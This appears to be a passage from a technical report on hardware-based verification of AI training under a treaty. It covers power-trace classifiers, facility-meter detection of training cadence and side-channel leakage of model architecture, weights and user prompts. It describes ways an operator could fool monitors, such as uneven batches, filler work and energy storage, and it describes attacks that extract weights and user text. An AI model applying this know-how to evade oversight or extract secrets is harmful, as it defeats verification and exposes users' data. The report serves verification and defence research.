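A signature of a whole run can't identify a new combination of known programs, as Granados, Probst and colleagues point out in *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads*. They divided each recording into phases and matched each phase separately. Kimpson's short windows have a similar advantage, because a burst of training stands out from the inference around it.

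Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, show how much upkeep a set of reference recordings needs on a busy machine. They grouped about 200,000 jobs from the Summit supercomputer in 2021 by the shape of their power use. Removing small and mixed groups left about 60,000 jobs in 119 classes. A classifier assigns each new job to a class or marks it as unknown. Every three to four months, the team looks for new groups among the unknown jobs, and a person decides whether to accept them.

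On Summit, a wrong decision might waste some electricity. Under a treaty, the person would have to decide whether a new pattern came from a legitimate program or from hidden training, and would probably need to see the code. Karimi and colleagues also used the scheduler's records to work out which job ran on which machines, and a verifier could not trust those records.

### Recording a reference for a security die

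A security die would measure a different signal from Kimpson's probe, so it would need its own reference recordings. Unlike the probe, a die on the logic rail could record average power, so hidden work would have to match the declared work's power level as well as its pattern. But temperature and ageing would shift the average readings, so relying on these readings might increase false alarms, though nobody has tested this.

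Before selling the package, the manufacturer could record the chip's signal while it runs standard programs, which would help calibrate the sensor. These recordings can't cover models and inference software that don't exist yet, so the recordings used to check declared work would have to be made later, while the chip runs the operator's own workloads.

Scher and Thiergart would send inspectors to the data centre, where they might live for a while with limited contact with their home country to reduce the risk of leaks. Scher and Thiergart expect questions about sports and about cybersecurity to produce similar signals, so inspectors could record the model answering harmless questions and never see sensitive ones. They acknowledge that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they read is the code that runs. This matters a great deal because 90 seconds of hidden training can make the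 monitor ineffective. A security die on the memory interface might help by checking that nothing rewrote the model's weights during the recording.

Baker and colleagues suggest recording permitted work on the verifier's own hardware. The operator could not corrupt the reference, but it would have to hand over its software, and the signature would have to carry over from the verifier's chips to the operator's. Kimpson used only one GPU, so nobody knows whether it would. Even on that GPU, a classifier that Kimpson built from separate recordings performed poorly. The recordings used the same probe and followed Gargiulo and Kulp's workload design, but the classifier detected only 0.6% of the hardest co-located run and flagged all prompt processing as training. Because the hardware was identical, the mismatch must have come from the workloads, the recording sessions or both.

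How well a reference works also depends on when it was recorded. With the complete reference, recorded over several days, the check flagged only five of 850 text-generation windows from five runs on four days, and each was the first window of its run. When Kimpson used about four minutes from a single run as the reference, a similar check flagged 29% of text generation from other days, compared with 11% from the rest of the same run. Results for idle time were less stable, with the complete check flagging 9% of windows on one day and 0.1% the day before. The recording equipment lacked a filter to remove frequencies too high for it to capture, and Kimpson calculates that these could have contributed up to 13 times as much variance as the genuine idle signal. A security die would need such a filter.

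If an operator declared 20 workloads and inspectors recorded each one in four 14-minute sessions, each chip would need about 19 hours of recording. The chips could do useful work throughout, so the main drawback would be that inspectors need access to the code. If recordings from one chip can't serve as references for another, inspectors would have to supervise recordings on all 10,000 chips, though many could run at the same time.

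New inference methods would require new recordings. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This probably makes the signal from text generation look more like that of prompt processing, and Kimpson's check flagged every window of prompt processing when the reference lacked it. An operator who adopted speculative decoding without a new recording would probably set off alarms across the site. Each new recording would also give a dishonest operator another chance to hide some training in it, so the verifier might have to limit how often the operator could change its declared software.

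A permanently attached die that records continuously would measure work that occasional inspections can miss. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes a detector that learned only from the power recordings of untampered chips. It recognised several kinds of tampering while the chips ran a standard encryption task, but it did no better than chance on a backdoor that a separate command activated, because the backdoor never ran during the test. Similarly, testing an accelerator with a standard workload would not reveal training that runs at other times.

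## Evidence at data-centre scale: simulated power and operating facilities

When a training run uses thousands of chips, they compute and wait together, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls with each training step. The laboratory studies used at most eight GPUs and could record little of this pattern. Operators of large sites have measured it, mainly because the power swings threaten their equipment and the grid. Researchers have used simulations to study whether a verifier could detect it with a facility meter, but nobody appears to have tested such a detector at an operating site.

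### Power swings at large sites

A GPU's power drops whenever it pauses to exchange gradients, and this repeated rise and fall is the iteration cadence. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, gives power readings from a large production run on racks of H100s. It reports that a GPU's power can be close to its rated maximum during arithmetic and close to its idle level during an exchange. Most of the variation in power was at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second (hertz). *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for racks, puts an H100's drop at about 80% within milliseconds. If 50,000 H100s each dropped by 80% of their 700-watt rating at once, the site's load would fall by 28 megawatts.

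Meta reported instant power swings of tens of megawatts when it described Llama 3's training in 2024. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* quotes this passage and describes a setting that engineers added to PyTorch to fill gaps in computation with dummy work.

The rhythm can also be visible from outside a site. The review *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of grid measurements by the utility Dominion in which data-centre load cycled at about 0.40 hertz. Engineers first took this for a stability problem. Dominion also recorded an oscillation at 14.7 to 14.8 hertz that lasted about two hours, which the facility's owner traced to the backup power units. A regular pattern on the grid can therefore come from equipment that does no computing.

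Public recordings of whole sites are scarce. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an open collection of 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs, with a power reading from each GPU every 100 milliseconds. The readings come from the chips' own telemetry, and the main fine-tuning runs used four GPUs each. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) uses a model to scale similar H100 recordings up to a whole facility.

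### How operators smooth the swings

Operators have strong reasons to remove this signal even if they are not hiding training. Power swings at certain frequencies can make turbine shafts in power stations vibrate or set off oscillations between regions of the grid. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a May 2026 alert from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause such oscillations. The swings also damage the sites' own equipment. In *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) cites one person as saying that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site had developed cracks and that batteries there now smooth the load.

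Meta smooths its power draw with filler work. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. A small program runs constantly on each GPU and can draw nearly 800 watts by issuing arithmetic instructions whenever the training job leaves the circuits free. It backs off when its own instructions slow down, which indicates that the training job needs the circuits. Training slowed by less than 3%, and the pulses disappeared from the site's power draw.

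NVIDIA's GB200 can also smooth power in firmware. Users set a limit on how fast power may change and a floor below which it may not fall. In a simulation Choukse and colleagues ran on their H100 recording, a floor at 90% of rated power increased the job's energy use by 10.5%. The floor can't go above 90%, and the chip may briefly exceed its rating by 10%, so swings of about 20% of rated power remain, or 240 watts on a 1,200-watt GB200.

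Energy storage wastes less power. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes capacitors in the rack's power supplies that hold 65 joules per GPU. The capacitors charge while the GPUs wait and discharge while the GPUs compute. In a test with a language-model training job, they cut peak grid power by 30% and removed most of the variation at the rack's input.

As a rough check, suppose a GPU draws 1,000 watts for 0.65 seconds of each one-second step and 700 watts for the rest. Its average draw is 895 watts, so to flatten the load, storage must absorb 195 watts for 0.35 seconds, or about 68 joules. The GB300's capacitors hold nearly that much. A drop to 200 watts would require about 180 joules, and the energy required would grow in proportion to the length of the step. *EasyRider* uses storage in the rack to spread millisecond changes over 30 seconds or more,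 which would flatten even slow training steps.

### Simulating a facility meter

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a verifier that meters the power of a whole facility. The operator declares that the facility's main job is inference but may secretly run training instead. Either way, the main job accounts for 90% of the peak computing load, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The verifier has to decide from five minutes of power readings whether the main job is training.

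The training signal follows a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of grid stability. Each run has a step frequency between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz. Power is high for 55 to 80% of each step and about 30% lower for the rest, and step length varies randomly by about 10%.

The cadence of a real run also drifts. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so a single overheating GPU or congested network link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes alone shift training speed by 1 to 2% over a day. The team therefore added a slow drift to the cadence in Ko and Zhu's model and tested versions with typical deviations of up to 1.5 hertz.

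Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so the team wrote its own inference model. It represents token generation as random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 hertz, and prompts as brief pulses at random times. The simulation treats all the inference as one large server, which makes it noisier than a real site, where the fluctuations of many independent servers would partly cancel.

### Following a wandering cadence

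A steady cadence produces a sharp peak in the power spectrum, which shows how strongly the load varies at each frequency, but drift in the cadence smears that peak. The team compared two standard tests for a fixed frequency with a Viterbi tracker, which sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a signal whose frequency changes.

The tracker cuts the five-minute recording into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each. Placed side by side, these spectra form a spectrogram, a map of how strong each frequency is over time. The tracker divides the range from 0.3 to 1.7 hertz into 23 narrow bands and looks for the path through the map that stays on the strongest bands without jumping about. The score of a path is

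V = (1/N) × [ΣL − Σ|change in band|]

where N is the number of slices. L is the logarithm of the strength of the band on the path, divided by the median strength of all bands in that slice. The second sum subtracts one point for each band the path moves between slices. The tracker finds the path with the highest score and reports training if V exceeds a threshold of about 0.91, which 1% of simulated training-free recordings also exceed.

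When the cadence is 7.4 times as strong as the median in every slice, L is 2. V is then 2 if the cadence stays in one band. If it moves one band between each slice and the next, the path loses 35 points and V is (72 − 35)/36, or about 1.03, which is still above the threshold. Random inference fluctuations also have strong bands, but in different places in each slice, so a path that follows them loses most of what it gains. The team's example inference recording scored 0.73.

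When the operator did not try to hide the runs, the tracker detected every run whose cadence strayed by up to 0.4 hertz and 96% of those that strayed by 1.5 hertz. The better fixed-frequency test detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of those that strayed by 0.4 hertz.

Detection held up when the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With a one-second average, detection fell to 32%, because a one-hertz cycle has the same average over any full second. A meter that filters out frequencies too high for it to capture would need about 3.4 readings a second.

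Existing equipment may not meet this standard. At Meta's site, the rack power supplies report a one-second running average, and the monitoring system logs it every few seconds. Even if a verifier could trust those readings, they would be too slow for the tracker.

### What it costs to hide

The team tested eight ways to hide training, at 46 settings in total. The tracker still detected at least 95% of recordings at 43 of those settings. Adding random idle time between steps hid at most 24% of recordings, and at that setting training took 159% longer per token.

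Varying the work per step was much more effective. Normally, each simulated step accumulated gradients from eight small batches. The operator instead drew a different number of batches for each step, so the steps varied widely in length and the cadence became less regular. This didn't slow the GPUs down, because they never sat idle. The team also tested a version that kept the average at eight batches per step.

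| Uneven work per step | Share of five-minute recordings hidden | Extra tokens needed to reach the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| A few very long steps, averaging 25 batches | 55% | 267% |
| Average kept at eight batches | 73% | 93% |

The extra tokens are needed because the model learns less per token from a very large batch. A standard formula for the progress from one step is B/(B + B_noise), where B is the number of batches and B_noise measures how much the gradients differ between batches. The team measured a B_noise of about 14, so 8 batches give 0.36 units of progress and 64 batches give 0.82. Eight times the work therefore produces only 2.3 times the progress.

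A 93% increase would make a 100-day run take 193 days unless the operator added chips. The team measured this increase by training a 30-million-parameter model on one A100. Tuning the training settings for the evasion lowered it to 81%. The increase may be smaller for a large model. For the first version, the formula predicts an increase of 163% with the measured B_noise, but only 53% if B_noise is 128. An operator who normally trains with batches that are small relative to B_noise could therefore hide a run with a smaller increase. The team also tried only a limited set of schedules, so a schedule with a smaller increase may exist.

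### Watching for a whole day

A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording would mean about three false alarms a day at every site, so the team combined the recordings into one running test. Each recording gets a p-value, the share of 5,000 simulated training-free recordings that score at least as high. The test converts each p-value into a factor, 1/(2√p), and keeps a running product of the factors. A recording with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, while an ordinary one with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. The alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000, which would take five recordings in a row with p-values of 0.01.

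Three of 2,000 simulated days without training raised an alarm. At that rate, a site would have a false alarm about once every two years, compared with the thousands a day implied by per-chip monitoring. The estimate assumes that the simulation resembles a real site and that one false alarm does not make another more likely.

Over a day, the test caught every run that used the first version of uneven work, all within six hours. It caught 87% of runs that used the second version, which hid 73% of individual recordings. The 87% is an average over randomly chosen cadences. Runs with cadences between about 0.9 and 1.3 hertz were much harder to detect, and the tracker flagged only 1 to 7% of their recordings.

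An operator who knows the detector could choose a cadence in that range. If all the runs that went undetected for the whole day were in that range, they made up about a third of the runs there. For about one run in eight, the running total did not tend to grow, so continuing the same test for longer wouldn't help.

### What the simulation leaves open

All the recordings were synthetic. Ko and Zhu took their training model from published measurements, but nobody has checked the inference model against real services. The team plans to test the tracker on several GPUs with an external meter.

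The model of inference power may be too irregular. Wang and colleagues found that inference power can follow a regular cycle when a server handles a fixed number of requests at a time. The requests start and finish together, so the period is close to the average time per request. If a server generates 50 tokens a second for each user, answers of about 30 to 170 tokens would put this period within the tracker's search range. Random arrivals and independent servers would weaken the pattern at a chatbot service, but large batch jobs, such as labelling millions of documents, could preserve it.

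The team tested five simulated loads that weren't training, including requests arriving in regular waves, a non-AI program with a training-like cycle, and an oscillating power controller. It also built three classifiers, two that combine the tracker's score with other features and a random forest that uses the shape of the power trace. All three wrongly labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training. A real A100 has a similar controller oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz, but the controllers of separate chips would not stay in step. Across 10,000 chips, their combined power swing should therefore be about 100 times that of one chip, compared with 10,000 times for synchronous training.

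A verifier could list each site's known rhythms and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments. An operator who knew the list could then shift a training run's cadence into one of the ignored ranges. Permitted small training runs cause a similar problem because they have their own cadence.

The search range may also start too high for the largest runs. Llama 3.1 405B's 6.2-second steps correspond to 0.16 hertz, about half the lowest frequency the tracker examines. Its power cycle would probably also contain weaker components at multiples of that frequency, some of them within the range, but the team didn't test steps that slow. A verifier could use longer slices to search lower frequencies. The method also targets synchronous training, so it largely doesn't cover low-communication training.

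Smoothing may be the most serious gap, because it is already becoming standard. One of the eight evasions raised power during the exchange phase towards the computing level, much as filler work does, and the tracker still detected every run. The small background training runs may explain this, because their cadences would have stood out more clearly beside a nearly flat main job than they did beside noisy inference. At a site like Meta's, where the filler removed the pulses, there might be nothing left to detect. The team did not simulate energy storage, and acknowledges that a large enough store would erase any signal at the meter.

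### A die inside the package

A security die would measure power before any storage in the rack or building smooths it. NVIDIA designed the GB300 rack to tolerate rapid power swings internally, so those swings should still reach a sensor beside the compute die. Firmware power floors and filler work act on the GPU itself, so they would also affect the die's readings. The comparison below is inferred from equipment descriptions because nobody has measured the same training run at all three positions.

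| Sensor position | Effect of a firmware floor or filler work | Effect of storage in the rack | Effect of storage for the whole site | Chips per sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security die | Dips shrink or disappear | None | None | One |
| Meter on a power panel feeding several racks | Dips shrink or disappear | Dips shrink or disappear | None | About 144 at Meta's site |
| Facility meter | Dips shrink or disappear | Dips shrink or disappear | Depends on which side of the storage the meter is on | All |

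The verifier could also move a conventional meter. The simulation team suggests placing one between the storage and the accelerators, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge at the training cadence. If the storage is in the rack, the meter would have to be there too. Installing meters in thousands of racks would be a lot of work, but inspectors could add them to existing machines, which they can't do with a security die.

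A die with separate sensors for the logic and memory rails could distinguish some of the filler work from training. Meta's program uses only data already in the GPU's registers, so it adds arithmetic power without adding memory traffic. Memory power should therefore still rise and fall with the training steps while logic power stays level. A die on the interconnect could time the gradient exchanges directly. An operator could respond by writing filler that also uses memory, but this would probably slow the real job more.

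Filler work also makes it harder to estimate operations because it consumes energy and performs real arithmetic that serves no purpose. A verifier would have to allow for it when calculating how much covert work a chip could be doing. Choukse and colleagues point out that a useful low-priority job could fill the gaps instead of dummy work. An operator could declare its filler as dummy calculations but run covert inference instead, and the security die would record similar power either way.

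The die should be able to detect the cadence from one chip if that chip is part of a large run. On a single A100 training alone, the cadence changed the power by only a few watts out of about 370, because the chip never waited for others. In a large run, the same kind of chip would wait during part of every step, so its power would dip much further.

### Estimating the size of a run

One die can't show whether its chip belongs to a run on 100 chips or 100,000. A facility meter gives only a rough idea of the number of chips, because the size of a power swing depends on both how many chips there are and how far each one's power drops. A 10-megawatt swing could come from 10,000 chips that each drop by 1,000 watts or from about 33,000 that each drop by 300 watts.

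Matching the cadence across many packages might give a better count. This is an inference from how synchronous training works, and no source tests it. Every chip waits for the slowest, so a delay anywhere lengthens the same step for all of them. Each die could record when its chip's power dipped, and the verifier could group the chips whose steps lengthened and shortened together.

Measurements give some support for this. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power peaks of GPUs and racks in one training job were misaligned by only milliseconds, which is small compared with a step of about a second. Wang and colleagues define a measure of how closely the power draw of the GPUs in one server changes together. It compares the steepest changes in the server's total power with the sum of the steepest changes of its individual GPUs. The value is close to 1 when the changes coincide and lower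 when they partly cancel. A verifier could apply the same measure to chips in different servers.

If step lengths vary randomly by 10%, as in Ko and Zhu's model, separate runs should be easy to tell apart. Two unrelated runs with the same average step length would have steps within 2% of each other about 11% of the time, and the chance of this happening ten times in a row is about one in three billion. Among 10,000 chips there are about 50 million pairs, so ten seconds of readings would probably produce no accidental matches. The dies would need synchronised clocks, and steadier training runs would take longer to tell apart.

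The group's size would limit how much training it could have done. If the largest matching group was 5,000 A100s and stayed together for 30 days, it could have performed at most about 4 × 10²⁴ sixteen-bit operations at the published peak rate, which is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. This limit does not depend on the chips' energy per operation. Some inference would also produce matching groups, because chips that split one model between them work in step. On Meta's GB200 racks, up to 72 GPUs share the fastest links, so a verifier might ignore groups of that size and investigate groups of thousands.

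An operator could try to split a large run into groups that appear unrelated. Adding a different delay to each group wouldn't work in synchronous training, because every group would have to wait for the longest delay. However, filler work could hide the dips on the logic rail, and groups that exchange results only every few hundred steps would each have their own rhythm. The verifier would then count several small runs and have no evidence from power alone that they were training the same model.

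## What side-channel attacks show about the secrets in the same signal

A sensor detailed enough to recognise training may also pick up the operator's trade secrets and its users' conversations. Security researchers have tried for years to extract such secrets from AI hardware, and their results indicate what an operator would risk by letting a verifier install a sensor. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes simple power analysis, which looks for visible patterns in a power recording, such as the boundaries between a model's layers. Differential power analysis compares many recordings statistically and can extract weights or bits of the input.

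### Model architecture

AI companies often keep a model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) secret. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recovered it with a $3 magnetic sensor placed within millimetres of a GPU's power cable and read 47,000 times a second. The GPU briefly idles between operations, so the signal drops at each boundary. On a Titan V, a consumer card, their software matched 96.8% of the samples to the right operation and reconstructed the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. The signal depended on the type of operation and not on the numbers being multiplied, so it did not reveal the weights. The attack worked best when the software had been trained on the same type of GPU. On types absent from its training data, accuracy ranged from 61% to 94%.

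Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), did the same with a radio antenna that fits in a backpack. They tested five consumer GPUs on 260 networks that their software had not seen. The networks had up to 152 layers and included versions of BERT. From one metre away, the software identified the layer type correctly for 97.6% of the signal and got 94.0% of layer settings, such as filter size, right. In tests on one of the cards, a concrete wall lowered these figures only to 96.1% and 85.7%. Accuracy on layer types was about 87% at five metres but fell to 42% at seven. Xiao and colleagues also recorded larger language models and could see a pattern in the signal, but they did not reconstruct those models or test a model split across several GPUs.

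The signal also spreads through a computer's shared power supply. Arefin and Serwadda (2024) plugged a current sensor into a desktop computer's USB or HDMI port and used it to identify which family of neural network the GPU was running (*Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights*).

### Weights

Weights are much harder to extract than architecture. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network by holding a probe directly over the bare silicon of a Jetson Orin Nano and taking 20 billion samples a second. The paper gives both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average number of recordings needed. The attack also required control over the network's inputs, because the team set most of them to zero to make each result depend on a single weight. An attacker can't do this to a language model, because the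 model converts every token into a fixed list of numbers before the first calculation.

Horvath and colleagues then tried a language model with about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B, on an RTX 4090 gaming card, with the antenna a metre away behind glass. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a calculation and had to pick the last from 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. They call this a proof of concept that is not yet practical. The number of tokens the model had generated was clearly visible in the same recordings without any statistical analysis.

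### User text

Mixture-of-experts models may leak the text they process, because they send each token to only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts, and the choice depends on the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model that picks 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. They trained a decoder on 100 million tokens of known text and the matching expert choices. Given only the choices for a new 32-token passage, the decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens. Identifying one token takes about 18 bits, and the choices across the 24 layers carry up to 206 bits, though much of that is repeated from layer to layer.

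Nuriyev and Kulp gave the decoder the exact choices from every layer, not sensor measurements, and accuracy fell when they replaced some choices with random ones. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, did measure the choices, but with software running on the same machine as the model. On an RTX A6000 workstation card and an ordinary processor, they report 92.8% success in reconstructing model responses and 99.8% in inferring private details in health-record prompts.

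The amount that leaks depends on how the service handles requests. A model processes all the tokens in a prompt together, so Ding and colleagues could measure only how many went to each expert, but that was enough to distinguish topics. Prompts about the common cold and about haemophilia produced significantly different loads on 353 of the model's 1,664 experts, and prompts about two kinds of cancer did so on 85. A busy service also generates text for many users at once, which should make it harder to tell which experts each user's tokens went to. If 64 users' tokens were each sent to 4 of 32 experts at random, a given expert would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of going unused, so a list of the experts in use would reveal almost nothing.

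### Whether a die would see more

The physical attacks that recovered architecture or weights all used consumer cards or a small development board. The only physical measurements here from a data-centre accelerator are recordings of an H200's supply current, which Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson used to identify the type of work, not to extract secrets. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a leak between users who share one GPU through Multi-Instance GPU, an NVIDIA feature that divides a GPU into isolated partitions. One user's program could identify, with about 90% accuracy, the kind of AI model another user was running, and could estimate how many tokens that model had processed to within about five. This leak runs through software, not a power sensor.

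A security die on the power rails would be closer to the compute die than the attackers' probes were. It would also record for months, while the recordings Xiao and colleagues used lasted 0.12 seconds on average. Maia and colleagues suggest that recording training might improve their attack because training repeats the same network. If a verifier could align the recordings of a million one-second training steps, about 12 days of training, averaging them would cut random noise a thousandfold.

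Extracting weights would probably be harder for the die than for the probe in *Kraken*. That probe was over one small part of a chip with eight active processing blocks, while a rail sensor measures the total current of a whole accelerator, and an H100 has 132 such blocks. The attack also relied on differences lasting a few clock cycles, while each sample at 38,000 samples a second would cover about 24,000 cycles of the Jetson's clock.

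A die on the memory interface is a greater risk. Each expert's weights are stored at different addresses, so a die that recorded addresses could identify the expert choices without inferring them from power. If it sat on the unencrypted side, it could copy the weights as well. Power sensors could also reveal expert choices when the operator stores different experts on different chips. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that an attacker might then need to know only which chip was active. The synchronised dies that could estimate the size of a training run would record this.

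### Defences that also blind the verifier

An operator can hide its secrets by disturbing the signal. Maia and colleagues ran unrelated work on the GPU during their attack, and their software's accuracy fell below 50% once that work used about half of the GPU. Adding unnecessary operations to the network also prevented the reconstruction but slowed inference. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest running dummy computation to hide which experts are active.

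For a verifier, this dummy work causes the same problems as the filler that smooths power swings. Two other suggestions would interfere less with the verifier's measurements. Horvath and colleagues note that metal shielding would block a distant antenna, but it would not affect a sensor inside the package. Nuriyev and Kulp also propose periodically changing which expert is which, so that a decoder trained on old choices stops working. Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure the overhead of any of their defences. Because shielding protects the operator from outsiders, the operator's remaining concern is the die's own output.

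### How much detail the die needs to keep

Slowing the sensor down could help protect the operator, and the H200 classifier lost only about two percentage points of accuracy at 38,000 samples a second. However, that rate is probably still high enough to expose the architecture, since Xiao and colleagues did their reconstruction from a signal reduced to 10,000 samples a second. This comparison is an inference because the sensors and GPUs differ.

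Much slower sampling would hide more of a network's layer structure. ResNet-101, an image network with 101 layers, finishes in about 0.1 seconds on the GPUs that Xiao and colleagues used. Sampling 10,000 times a second gives about ten samples per layer. Sampling 400 times a second gives only 40 for the whole network, too few to show most layers. The phases of training differ most below 200 hertz, which 400 samples a second could just barely capture. However, nobody appears to have published a classifier's accuracy at that rate using a current probe.

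Larger models would still be exposed, because their layers take longer. The 80-layer model from the discussion of interconnect traffic takes a step every 10 seconds. If the forward pass takes a third of the step and handles the whole batch at once, each layer lasts about 42 milliseconds, or 17 samples at the slower rate. Splitting the layers among chips would hide some of them from any one die.

Slow sampling would also disable the added rule that detects diluted LoRA, the hardest disguise in the H200 tests, because the rule's 10-kilohertz frequency test needs at least 20,000 samples a second. So the detail needed to catch that disguise overlaps with the detail that reveals architecture. Even the power and temperature readings that GPUs give to ordinary users may be sensitive. *Energon* (2025) studies what these readings reveal about transformers, the type of network behind most language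 models, and the team reported the leak to NVIDIA as a vulnerability.

### Sending out only a verdict

A die could sample quickly, classify the work itself and delete the samples. Five seconds of data at 38,000 samples a second takes up about 380 kilobytes, and a random forest needs little computation. A signature check could also run inside the package. Kimpson's 57 minutes of baseline recordings come to about 17,000 numbers after the software reduces them to features, so the operator's reference recordings would never have to leave the package. The flexHEG guarantee processor follows the same principle.

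No published experiment appears to have measured what such a die would leak, but it cannot leak more bits than it sends. The table assumes the worst case, in which malicious firmware reads the weights and encodes them in its output. The model has 200 gigabytes of weights, and each of 10,000 dies sends a different part.

| What each die sends | Bits per die per day | Time to leak the model |
|---|---|---|
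| Every sample, at 16 bits | 53 billion | 4.4 minutes |
| 30 features every five seconds, at 16 bits each | 8.3 million | 19 days |
| A one-bit verdict every five seconds | 17,280 | 25 years |
| A one-bit verdict every day | 1 | 440,000 years |

Estimating operations needs more than a verdict, but not much more. A 32-bit energy total every hour adds 768 bits a day.

Small secrets are harder to protect this way. One-bit verdicts sent every five seconds could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 21 minutes, and a description of a model's architecture might take only a few hundred bits. Firmware that encoded data in its verdicts would raise many false alarms, which the operator would probably notice. It could hide data less noticeably in the timing of its messages, so the die should send them on a fixed schedule. The firmware could also hide data in digital signatures, because many signature schemes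 use a random number that it could choose. The die would need a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message.

### Letting both sides inspect the firmware

Both parties could read the firmware's source code, compile it themselves and check that the die runs the result. This would show the operator that it deletes its samples and sends nothing extra. It would not rule out a hidden change to the silicon, which is Cankaya's objection to any shared chip. A filter of resistors and capacitors, placed before the converter, would be easier to check than code. It would remove fast fluctuations before firmware could record them, but the verifier would lose that detail too.

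Open firmware also lets the operator see how the classifier works, which makes disguises easier to design. The verifier could keep the classifier's settings secret and let the operator inspect only the code that handles output, but the classifier could then be set to detect something outside the agreement, such as whether the model has more than 100 layers. For the same reason, the operator would need to inspect each retrained classifier.

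With only a verdict, inspectors would also have nothing to examine after an alarm, so they would have to ask the operator what the chip was doing, possibly thousands of times a day at a large site. The die could instead keep the last five minutes of samples, about 23 megabytes, encrypted so that opening them requires keys from both the inspectors and the operator. The operator would then reveal details of its work only when it agreed to open a recording, though frequent refusals would look suspicious.
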